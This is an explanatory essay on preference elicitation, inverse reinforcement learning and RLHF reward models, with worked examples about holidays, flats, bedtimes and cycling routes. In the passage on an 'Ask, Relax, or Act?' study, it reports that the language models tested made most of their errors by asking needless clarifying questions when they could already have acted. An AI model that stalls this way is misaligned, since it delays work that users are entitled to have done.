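# Learning what people want from their behaviour: preference elicitation, inverse reinforcement learning and mechanism design

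## Preferences, choices and the models that link them

Preference learning is the attempt to infer people's preferences from their choices, their answers to questions, and the reports they give when a decision depends on those reports. Economists and computer scientists have worked on it under several names. Preference elicitation means choosing questions and inferring preferences from the answers. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goals that would explain a person's recorded actions. Mechanism design is the search for rules that give members of a group a reason to report honestly when they might otherwise gain by misreporting what they want.

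The practical reason to infer objectives from behaviour is that they are hard to write down. Chess is an exception, because a programmer can state the objective in one line: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that learned from this objective by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players. Nobody has a similarly simple objective for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work on training robots. Travellers choosing a route also weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and few could state the weights. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred these weights from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

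A programmer could also copy people's behaviour without modelling their preferences, but that works only while circumstances stay the same. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour is a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust report that economists therefore first estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates.

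### Utility: order and size

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome over another. If a person can compare any two outcomes, and prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, an observer can usually summarise their preferences with a utility function, which gives the preferred outcome in any pair the higher number.

Suppose Ana prefers a holiday in Lisbon to one in Vienna, and one in Vienna to one in Oslo. A utility function that assigns the three cities 3, 2 and 1 represents her preferences, and so does one that assigns them 100, 2 and 1. Economists call such a function ordinal because only the order of its numbers has meaning.

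A travel agent who must choose for Ana under uncertainty needs to know more than how she ranks the cities. For example, the agent might have to choose between Vienna and a package that ends in Lisbon with probability 0.6 and in Oslo otherwise. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to assign utilities to outcomes using a person's choices among gambles. If Lisbon is given a utility of 1 and Oslo 0, the agent can find Vienna's utility by looking for the gamble between Lisbon and Oslo that Ana finds exactly as good as Vienna for certain. If she is indifferent when the chance of Lisbon is 0.7, Vienna's utility is 0.7, which is the gamble's expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities). The agent should book Vienna, since the package's expected utility is only 0.6.

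Utility of this second kind is cardinal. Its zero and unit are still arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the sizes of the steps can now be compared. For Ana, the step from Oslo to Vienna is more than twice the step from Vienna to Lisbon. This comparison requires the extra assumption that Ana ranks gambles by expected utility. Neither kind of utility measures pleasure, which is what most economists before the twentieth century meant by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that the modern theory starts with preferences and uses numbers to represent them.

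### What purchases reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. An observer can then check whether the shopper's choices contradict one another.

A shopper spends 9 euros a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 2 euros and pears 1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 1 pear. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 1 apple and 4 pears. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only 6 euros, leaving 3 for more fruit. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, the first purchase implies that the apple basket has higher utility than the pear basket, and the second implies the opposite, so no fixed utility function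 fits both. Perhaps the shopper's tastes changed, or the shopper took a high price as a sign of quality.

The hypothesis that people choose what they most prefer can be tested only with some restriction on what they can want, such as the assumption that more is better. A person who is indifferent among all baskets might buy anything, so a constant utility function fits every possible record of purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

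Samuelson thought that ruling out reversals between two baskets was enough to recover a utility function. Later work showed that longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, must be ruled out too. Sydney Afriat found the exact condition for a finite list of purchases in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), which a journal published in 1967. A revealed preference is strict if the rejected basket was cheaper than the chosen one. Afriat's theorem is that a strictly increasing utility function explains all the purchases if and only if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its starting point.

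The argument also shows how to build the function. For each purchase t, one looks for a utility level u(t) and a positive weight λ(t) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at those prices).

A solution exists exactly when the purchases contain no forbidden circle, and a computer can find a solution quickly. The utility of any other basket is then the smallest value of the right-hand side when that basket replaces s.

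Passing Afriat's test can reveal little about a shopper's preferences. Suppose the shopper had instead bought the pear basket when apples were expensive and the apple basket when pears were expensive. Each purchase would have cost 6 euros, and the other basket, at 9 euros, would have been unaffordable. These choices pass the test, but a utility function that ranks the apple basket first explains them just as well as one that ranks the pear basket first, because the shopper never turned down either basket for the other. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, prove more generally that when no chosen basket was affordable at the time of any other purchase, the constructed utilities can rank the baskets in any order.

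Most economists have not followed Samuelson in equating preference with choice, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves when, on the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. A sensible observer concludes that the offer changed the visitor's beliefs about the friend. Judged by the choices alone, the visitor's preferences would look inconsistent, because adding an option that the visitor does not take should not make tea worse than going home.

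To infer a person's preferences from their choices, an observer has to assume something about how those preferences lead to choices, including what the person believes, how far ahead they look and how reliably they pick what they prefer. Such an assumption is called a behavioural model. Afriat's model is about the strictest possible, since it assumes that a shopper always buys the best basket within their budget.

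### Choices with consequences

Much of what people do matters because of what it lets them do later, and a list of separate purchases doesn't capture this. The usual way to model it is with a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken.

Consider someone who decides every evening between an early night and a late film. The situation is whether the person is rested or tired that day. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next:

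| Situation | Action | Reward | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Early night | 2 | Rested |
| Rested | Film | 3 | Tired |
| Tired | Early night | 0 | Rested |
| Tired | Film | 1 | Tired |

Watching the film gives a reward of 1, and being tired gives a reward of -2. For simplicity, each action here has a certain outcome; if a baby next door might cry, the outcomes would be probabilistic. The last part of the model is the discount factor, here 0.9, which is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward for each step of delay.

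A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is the discounted sum of rewards that the person can expect from following it. For a person who starts rested, a policy of early nights has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20. A film every night has a value of 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 + … = 12. One film tonight followed by early nights from then on has a value of 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 19.2. Watching the film tonight is therefore a small mistake, since it lowers the value by 0.8 compared with early nights throughout.

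That last comparison, between single actions, is the one that matters for explaining choices. Write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + discount factor × expected value of the best action in the next situation.

For the rested person, Q is 20 for the early night and 19.2 for the film. Both figures depend on the discount factor as well as on the rewards. If it were 0.4, tomorrow's tiredness would weigh only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 against the film's immediate 1, and the same person, with the same reward function, would stay up every night. (The reverse problem, that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, is worse.)

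### Softmax choice and its two readings

A perfect optimiser with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 never watches the film. Real people sometimes do, and a single late night would be enough to refute the model. Observers therefore need a behavioural model with some give in it, and by far the most common is softmax choice:

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over all available actions b.

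Better actions are likelier, and no action is impossible. The noise parameter σ governs how much likelier. With σ = 1, the rested person chooses the early night with probability

exp(20) ÷ (exp(20) + exp(19.2)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69.

With σ = 0.1 the probability rises above 0.999, and with σ = 10 it falls to 0.52, close to chance. As σ shrinks to zero, the predicted choices approach those of a perfect optimiser.

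The formula is attractive because it can also be used to infer values from choices. An observer who sees 69 early nights in 100 rested days and assumes that σ = 1 can compute the difference in value between the two actions as log(69/31), or about 0.8. But that assumption does not come from the data. With σ = 2, the same record implies a difference of 1.6, and an observer who believed that people tend to pick the worse option would conclude that this person is better off with the film.

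Econometricians and computer scientists took up the problem separately. John Rust published his model of choices over time in 1987, building on Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices such as which product to buy. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first full treatment of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Researchers in that field began using softmax choice some years later.

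The two fields explain the noise differently. Economists assume that each action carries an extra reward that the person knows and the observer does not. For example, the person may have waited months for tonight's film, or they may have a headache. They add this reward to Q and always take the best action, so their choices look noisy only to the observer. If the extra rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale σ, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that a given action has the highest total.

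Many machine learning models assume that the person really does randomise. One version adds to the reward a bonus of σ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Maximising the sum again gives the softmax formula. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, but mention a more natural interpretation in which entropy represents the effort of gathering information before a choice. Another version treats the late nights as errors by someone who is trying to do what is best. The action values then generally differ somewhat, because a person who expects to choose perfectly from tomorrow on expects different future rewards from one who expects to keep making errors. In the bedtime example, the gap between the action values happens to be 0.8 in both versions.

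Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the hidden-tastes model and the entropy model, once their scales match, produce the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour, so no record of situations and actions, however long, can distinguish them. This hardly matters for predicting bedtimes, but it matters a good deal for a machine that is supposed to help. If the late nights reflect tastes the observer cannot see, each one was the right choice that evening, and the machine should leave the person alone. If they are errors, each leaves the person 0.8 worse off, and a reminder at ten o'clock would help.

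### Watching, asking and taking reports

How much an observer has to assume also depends on where the evidence comes from. The least intrusive source is watching people act for their own reasons, with real consequences. The observer doesn't choose the situations, so a machine that watches someone who is always rested learns nothing about what they do when tired. Because the person never explains their choices, the observer has to rely entirely on the behavioural model to interpret them.

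Asking lets the observer decide what to find out. Questions can also reveal preferences that no choice could show, such as which lottery prize a person would rather win, since nobody gets to choose the winning ticket. It is less clear how to interpret the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating an answer as one more piece of behaviour, on a par with a purchase, and treating it as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. In practice, most methods of preference elicitation take the first view and treat "I prefer A" as a choice of A, with softmax noise to allow for slips.

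Both sources are simplest to interpret when the person has no reason to mislead the observer, but people with a stake in the result may have one. Suppose a town council asks residents what a new street lamp would be worth to them. A resident who expects her answer to set her share of the bill has reason to name a low figure. If the council will pay and only wants to know where lamps are most needed, she has reason to name a high one. Her report can be inaccurate even if she knows what the lamp is worth to her and makes no mistake, because she chooses what to report, like any other action, for its consequences.

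## Learning preferences by asking questions

A letting agent's client has less reason to distort her answers than the resident with the street lamp, because the better the agent understands her, the better her flat is likely to be. But like most travellers choosing a route, she can't say how much a minute is worth to her, and if the agent asks, she will probably make up a number. She can more easily choose between two particular flats, and a few such choices can be enough to work out the number.

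### One question about two flats

Most methods of preference elicitation follow the same loop. The designer starts with a utility function that contains a few unknown numbers, called parameters, and a belief, which is a probability for each value the parameters might have. A program asks a question, updates the belief using the answer, and repeats until the belief satisfies a stopping rule. It then recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

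Suppose the client's utility for a flat is

utility = −rent − w × commuting minutes,

where the rent is in pounds a month and w is the extra rent she would pay to cut a minute from her journey. The agent thinks w is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8 pounds, and asks her to choose between two flats. Flat X costs 900 pounds and is 20 minutes from her work. Flat Y costs 810 pounds and is 50 minutes away. X costs 90 pounds more and saves 30 minutes, so it is better for her if w is above 90 ÷ 30 = 3, the question's break-even value.

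She chooses X. If clients pick the flat that is better for them 90 per cent of the time, the agent can update the belief with Bayes' rule. This means multiplying the probability of each w by the chance that a client with that w would choose X, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1:

| w | Belief before | Chance of choosing X | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
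| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The probability that w is above 3 has gone from 0.5 to 0.9. The answer is no help in telling 4 from 8, because clients with either value would usually choose X. (The fixed 90 per cent is a cruder behavioural model than softmax choice, in which mistakes become rarer as the gap between the flats grows.)

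If flat Y cost 720 pounds, the break-even value would be 6. Three of the four values of w would then favour Y, so the agent could usually guess the answer in advance and would learn less from it. If the client chooses Y, as is more likely, the probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 rise only from 0.25 to 0.32 each. In terms of information theory, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about w, the same as for two coin tosses. On average, the question with break-even 3 removes 0.53 bits and the question with break-even 6 removes 0.41.

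### What an answer is worth

The less informative question can still be the better one to ask. Suppose the agent has only two flats to let: P, at 1,000 pounds and 10 minutes, and Q, at 850 pounds and 40 minutes. P is better if w is above 5, so the agent needs to know whether w is 8. Distinguishing 2 from 4 wouldn't change its recommendation. If it asks nothing, the agent should recommend Q, because at the average w of 3.75, Q is better by 150 − 30 × 3.75 = 37.50 pounds a month.

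The expected value of information is how much an answer improves the recommendation on average. In the question with break-even 3, if the client chooses X, the average w rises to 5.55 and the agent should switch to P, which is now better by 16.50 pounds a month. If she chooses Y, the agent still recommends Q. The two answers are equally likely, so the question is worth 8.25 pounds a month. In the question with break-even 6, the client chooses X with a probability of only 0.3, but P is then better by 47.50 pounds, so the question is worth 0.3 × 47.50 = 14.25 pounds a month.

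The agent can use the same figures to decide when to stop asking questions. Recommending Q at the outset has an expected loss of 22.50 pounds, because there is a one in four chance that w is 8, in which case the client loses 90 pounds. Suppose the agent asks the question with break-even 6 and will stop once the expected loss is below 5 pounds. If the client chooses Y, the expected loss falls to 3.21 pounds and the agent can recommend Q. If she chooses X, P looks better, but its expected loss is still 20 pounds because she may have chosen X by mistake, so the agent should ask again.

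*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this method to the decision whether to have a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. The two tests then available raised the risk of miscarriage, and the standard advice was to test every woman over 35, however she felt about a miscarriage or about having a child with Down's syndrome. The decision model had 108 possible outcomes. A conventional interviewer would find the utility of each by asking about a series of gambles, like those for Ana's holidays, which could take hours.

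Chajewska and colleagues started instead from a prior belief based on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women. Their program asks about the gamble with the highest value of information, which may involve a different outcome each time. On average it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, or between 5.9 and 9.0 with a stricter stopping rule. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was at most 0.04 with the looser rule and 0.015 with the stricter one, though the worst single loss with the looser rule was 0.28. The program took its answers from recorded utility functions, so the test did not include mistakes or fatigue by respondents.

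To value a question, a program has to find the best recommendation after each possible answer. Questions about gambles can use any odds, so there are infinitely many to compare, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best question always uses odds at which two courses of action tie. The number of odds worth checking for each outcome grows only in proportion to the size of the decision tree. Planning whole sequences of questions is much harder because the number of possible combinations of questions and answers grows so quickly, so their program values each question as if it were the last.

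*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows that this shortcut can fail completely, using an example that amounts to the following. Six prizes stand in a circle. A person values two neighbouring prizes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, and the program doesn't know which two. It can choose an equal-chance lottery between any two neighbouring prizes or a safe option worth about 0.75. Learning that the person values prize 1 leaves two possible pairs, so the best lottery is then worth only (0.95 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.725. No single answer would justify giving up the safe option, so a program that looks one step ahead calculates that every question has a value of zero and recommends the safe option without asking anything. Two or three answers would have identified the pair, and the lottery between those two prizes is worth 0.95.

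Boutilier treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the situation directly. The hidden situation is the person's utility function, and the actions are questions, each with a penalty, and final recommendations. Solving the process gives a plan that covers every belief the program might reach and allows for wrong answers. For a problem with only four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main calculation took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The solution was approximate, and the program sometimes looped or asked pointless questions. These trials, too, had no human respondents.

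### Guarantees without probabilities

All these calculations depend on the initial belief, which may be little more than a guess. Minimax regret doesn't need one. The agent lists the values of w that are still possible and finds, for each flat, the most the client could lose by taking it instead of the best alternative. She could lose 120 pounds a month with flat P, if w is 1, and 90 with flat Q, if w is 8. Q has the smaller maximum regret, so the agent recommends it and can promise that she is losing no more than 90 pounds a month.

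If clients always answer correctly, the question with break-even 6 reduces the maximum regret to zero whatever the answer. The question with break-even 3 may leave it at 30 pounds, because a client who chooses X could have a w of 4 or 8. Both criteria therefore favour break-even 6 here, but they would disagree if the agent knew that only one client in a hundred had a w of 8. A single answer that was 90 per cent reliable would then never change the recommendation, so it would have no expected value. But the maximum regret would still be 90 pounds until the agent ruled out a w of 8.

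The guarantee depends on correct answers. Minimax methods usually discard every utility function that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true one. A Bayesian program only lowers the true function's probability, and later answers can raise it again.

Minimax regret takes little computation when the list of decisions is short. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier solve one linear program (a standard optimisation problem that computers handle quickly) for every ordered pair of decisions, so a list of thirty decisions requires 870. Choosing which question to ask is harder. An obvious rule is to pick the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret the most, but sometimes every question has an answer that doesn't reduce regret, and the rule gives no basis for choosing one. Wang and Boutilier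 avoid this problem by weighting each answer by its probability. They use these probabilities only to choose questions, so the guarantee on regret doesn't depend on them.

Products with many features need more elaborate methods, because a computer cannot list every combination. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, tested several on a car-rental problem with 150 unknown utility parameters, using simulated customers who never made mistakes. One of the best strategies was to take the car the system would currently recommend and the alternative that could make the customer regret that choice most, then ask about whichever of their features had the most uncertain value. After 80 questions, maximum regret had dropped from 18 per cent of the best car's utility to under 2 per cent. Exact calculation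 took 83 seconds a question, but stopping it after 5 seconds worked just as well, and a simpler strategy that took 0.1 seconds was nearly as good. Asking about the most uncertain parameter overall did much worse, because it wasted questions on combinations that nobody could rent.

Expected value of information suits a clinic that has records from earlier patients and wants good results on average. Minimax regret is better for a buyer who is making one large purchase and wants to limit how much worse the choice could be than the best option. Boutilier and colleagues mention corporate purchasing, where clients object to missing possible savings even when that is unlikely to happen.

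### From comparisons to a reward model

The agent's method needs a formula that connects a flat's features to its utility. If there is no such formula, an observer can still give each option a utility of its own and estimate it from comparisons. The usual behavioural model for this is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

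This is softmax choice with two options and σ = 1. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If people choose A over B 75 times in 100, the estimated utility gap between A and B is log(75/25), or about 1.1. If they also choose B over C 75 times in 100, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that they would choose A over C 90 times in 100, even though nobody has compared the two. If people chose A over C only 75 times in 100 in a direct test, no set of utilities would fit all three results exactly, and the estimates would be a compromise.

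The zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary, as it was for Ana's holidays. If an option wins every comparison, its estimated utility grows without limit, so statisticians usually add a penalty for large values.

Estimating a separate utility for each option doesn't work for options that nobody has compared, and a machine that writes text or moves a robot produces new options all the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model, a neural network that takes an output and returns a number. People called raters compare outputs, and developers adjust the network until the differences between its numbers fit the raters' choices. The network can then score outputs that no rater has seen.

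Paul Christiano and colleagues brought this method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the two totals went into the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusted on the assumption that raters answered at random 10 per cent of the time. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour of human time, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. To choose the clips, the researchers trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They regarded this as a crude substitute for calculating the expected value of information, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

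With a language model, the rater sees a prompt and two answers. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, it predicts that the rater will choose the first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82. Training minimises −log of the probability given to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the rater chooses the first answer and 1.70 if they choose the second, so the less probable choice changes the reward model more. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

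The letting agent was learning about one client, whereas a reward model usually pools the choices of many raters. If 60 per cent of raters prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, the fitted difference in reward is log(60/40), or about 0.4, the same as for one person who chose short answers 60 per cent of the time. The fitted rewards can also be wrong if the Bradley-Terry formula misdescribes how people choose.

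### Language models as interviewers

Open questions can uncover preferences that the designer did not think of. For example, a rental agent who asks only about rent and commuting will not discover that the client owns a piano. Until recently, though, only a person could ask open questions and make sense of the replies.

For *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 people, who each spent five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants with open questions, some with yes-or-no questions and some by inventing cases for them to judge. Others wrote a description of their preferences without help. The same model then predicted each person's judgements of new cases from what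 they had provided.

The interviews produced better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten settings, and participants generally found them no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions on every topic, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to be sure of this for the topic of stealing bread. Descriptions may do worse because they leave out cases that people would accept. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

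Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a smaller model to do it. A language model removed details one at a time from written profiles of people's taste in films, from the most specific to the most general, and wrote a question to recover each one. Training on these questions in reverse order taught the smaller model to begin with genres and work towards directors and special effects. The overlap in wording between the true profile and the model's reconstruction, measured by ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 to 0.68. Another language model played the users, and the profiles were themselves machine-written, so the result shows that the model can recover a text by asking about it. It is still unknown whether real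 filmgoers would get better recommendations.

Neither system keeps an explicit belief, so neither can calculate how useful its next question would be. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), which recommends investment portfolios, combines the conversation with the older mathematics. Its belief consists of 200 possible sets of weights on matters such as risk and fees, and each set has a probability. The initial belief is based on survey data about American investors. The program scores possible questions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. A language model then puts the highest-scoring question into words and turns free-text replies into evidence for updating the belief.

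With 75 portfolios to choose from, GUIDE had an average regret of 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier Bayesian systems began at 0.678 and 0.651, and after five questions their regret was still more than ten times GUIDE's. Much of GUIDE's early advantage came from the survey data and an opening phase of finding out what mattered to the investor; versions without these started above 0.44. With further questions, some of GUIDE's recommendations got worse again, and for two of the five types of investor, a version restricted to pairwise comparisons finished with lower regret. Claude Sonnet 5 played all the investors, whose hidden utility functions were weighted sums of portfolio features. GUIDE also assumes weighted sums, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would work for clients whose preferences take another form.

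An interviewer also has to know when to stop. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose acting if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might still have, and otherwise asking. Once the letting agent knows that w is not 8, flat Q is best for all the remaining values, so the agent can stop asking. In minimax regret terms, the rule is to stop when maximum regret reaches zero. The rule ignores the stakes, so the agent would ask another question even if the wrong flat could cost the client only ten pence.

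The researchers tested language models on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, for which a solver had computed the right decision. The tests involved no users, real or simulated. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6 per cent of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it could already have acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. The instructions caused some of this hesitation. In a separate set of paired tasks, one task in each pair called for action and the other did not. GPT-6 Astra got 77 per cent of these pairs right, and 98 per cent when it was told exactly what a response had to contain.

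Needless questions waste time, but even useful ones can have a drawback that a value-of-information calculation leaves out. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. The assistant asked half of the people two clarifying questions before it answered. In one scenario, it could ask whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant's answer could follow that preference and still break a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

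People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied with it. They also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including some with mistakes the researchers had planted. They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a matter the assistant had asked about. The assistant's answers were also better tailored to this group than to the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the tailoring.

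### Wording, order and options

Asking more questions tends to average out people's random mistakes, but not the effects of wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group was given the same options described in terms of deaths, either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

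Repeating a slanted question makes matters worse. Suppose the client's w is 2, but the agent keeps talking about how miserable crowded trains are, and she chooses the flat with the shorter commute. If this happens on three questions with a break-even value of 3, an agent who treats the answers as independent and 90 per cent reliable will assign a probability of 0.999 to w being above 3.

An interviewer can look for the point of indifference by lowering the odds of a gamble step by step, by alternating between high and low odds, or by repeatedly halving the range. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of procedure affects the measured utilities.

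The options on offer can also affect the answer. Suppose the agent adds a flat Z, at 920 pounds and 25 minutes, to the choice between X and Y. Z is worse than X in both respects, so hardly anyone should want it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982, in choices among products such as cars and restaurants, that adding such an option makes people more likely to choose the one that clearly beats it. The softmax model can't reproduce this effect, because in it a new option takes probability from all the others in the same proportion, so adding Z can only make X less likely. An agent who fitted the model to the client's choices would overestimate how much she cares about commuting.

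Designers can partly remedy these problems. Putting questions and options in random order stops one arrangement from slanting a whole survey, though it helps less with a single client who answers only a few questions. Describing the good and bad sides of every option helps keep the wording balanced, and Zheng and colleagues did this in their clarifying questions. Designers can also ask about clear cases first, since people are most easily swayed when they are nearly indifferent. The value-of-information program for prenatal tests tended to do this anyway. On a scale from 0 to 1, its first gamble was on average 0.41 from the point of indifference, and its third was 0.13.

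Interviewing people might change what they say they want. To check for this, Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the later judgements of participants interviewed by GPT-4 with those of participants who had written their own descriptions, and found no shift. But they compared the proportion of each group that answered yes, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

A more direct check is to ask the same person the same thing in two ways. If the client's answers suggest a w of 2 when the questions are about rent and 8 when they are about trains, the agent can show her both answers and let her reconsider. If she still can't decide, the agent can treat both values as possible and recommend the flat with the smaller maximum regret. Here P and Q both have a maximum regret of 90 pounds a month, so this rule can't choose between them, but the agent has a reason to look for another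 flat.

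## Inferring a reward function from observed actions

The letting agent could choose its questions, but an observer can only use the choices people happen to make. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from these choices, which often form a sequence, like the turns on a journey.

The observer starts with demonstrations, which are records of the situations a person was in and the actions they took. The observer also needs features, meaning measurable things the person might care about, such as minutes and hills. Most methods require the dynamics as well, to work out where other actions would have led. In the simplest case the reward function is a weighted sum,

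reward = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …,

and the observer has to find the weights. Some methods return a single set of weights, and others return a probability for each possible set.

### A cyclist with two routes

A cyclist rides to work either along a flat route or over a hill. The hilly route takes 30 minutes. When the flat route takes 40 minutes, she chooses it 80 per cent of the time. When roadworks stretch it to 50 minutes, she takes each route half the time.

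Let m be the weight of a minute and h the weight of a hill, and assume softmax choice with σ = 1. The difference in value between the routes is then the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

40-minute flat route: 40m − (30m + h) = log(0.8/0.2), so 10m − h = 1.386

50-minute flat route: 50m − (30m + h) = log(0.5/0.5), so 20m − h = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 10m = −1.386. So m is about −0.139 and h is about −2.77, which means she dislikes a hill as much as 20 minutes of riding.

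The first observation alone doesn't determine either weight, because any pair with h = 10m − 1.386 fits it. She might not mind riding time at all (m = 0 and h = −1.386). If m is −1, she dislikes a hill as much as 11.4 minutes of riding, and if m is −0.01, as much as almost two and a half hours. The roadworks make it possible to determine both weights because they change the time without changing the hill.

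As in the bedtime example, doubling σ would double both weights, but a hill would still cost 20 minutes.

### Why not just copy her?

A machine could instead copy her policy directly, which is called behavioural cloning. Cloning needs no model of the dynamics or theory of what she wants but, as with the Danish car tax, past behaviour is a poor guide to new circumstances. If the flat route takes 60 minutes, a clone has no data on what she would do, whereas her weights predict that she will choose it 20 per cent of the time. They also imply that she would be better off on a flat 35-minute canal path that she has never tried, which a clone would never take.

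A reward function can also be much more compact than a policy. A navigation policy has to specify what to do on every road for every destination, so the number of entries grows with the square of the number of roads. A reward function needs only one set of entries for all destinations. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for learning rewards. They also point out that a copied policy's mistakes compound. An early wrong turn leads to roads where the policy has few examples to follow, and the total loss can grow with the square of the journey's length.

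### Maximum margin and feature matching

The earliest methods assumed that people act perfectly. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell began with a complete policy and worked out which reward functions make it optimal. In every situation, the policy's action must have a value at least as high as every alternative. Each requirement is a linear inequality in the rewards, so linear programming can find a solution.

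Too many reward functions fit the observed actions. As Martin points out in his lecture slides, one of them is a reward of zero for everything, just as a constant utility function fits any record of purchases. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that makes the person's actions better than the next-best ones by the largest margin, while limiting the size of the rewards.

A large margin does not show that the inferred rewards are right, though. Suppose the person choosing between early nights and late films always goes to bed early. With the true rewards of 1 for a film and −2 for being tired, the early night is better by 0.8. If the observer lets each reward be anything from −2 to 2, the margin is largest, at 3.8, when both rewards are −2, so an observer who picks the rewards with the largest margin would wrongly conclude that this person dislikes films.

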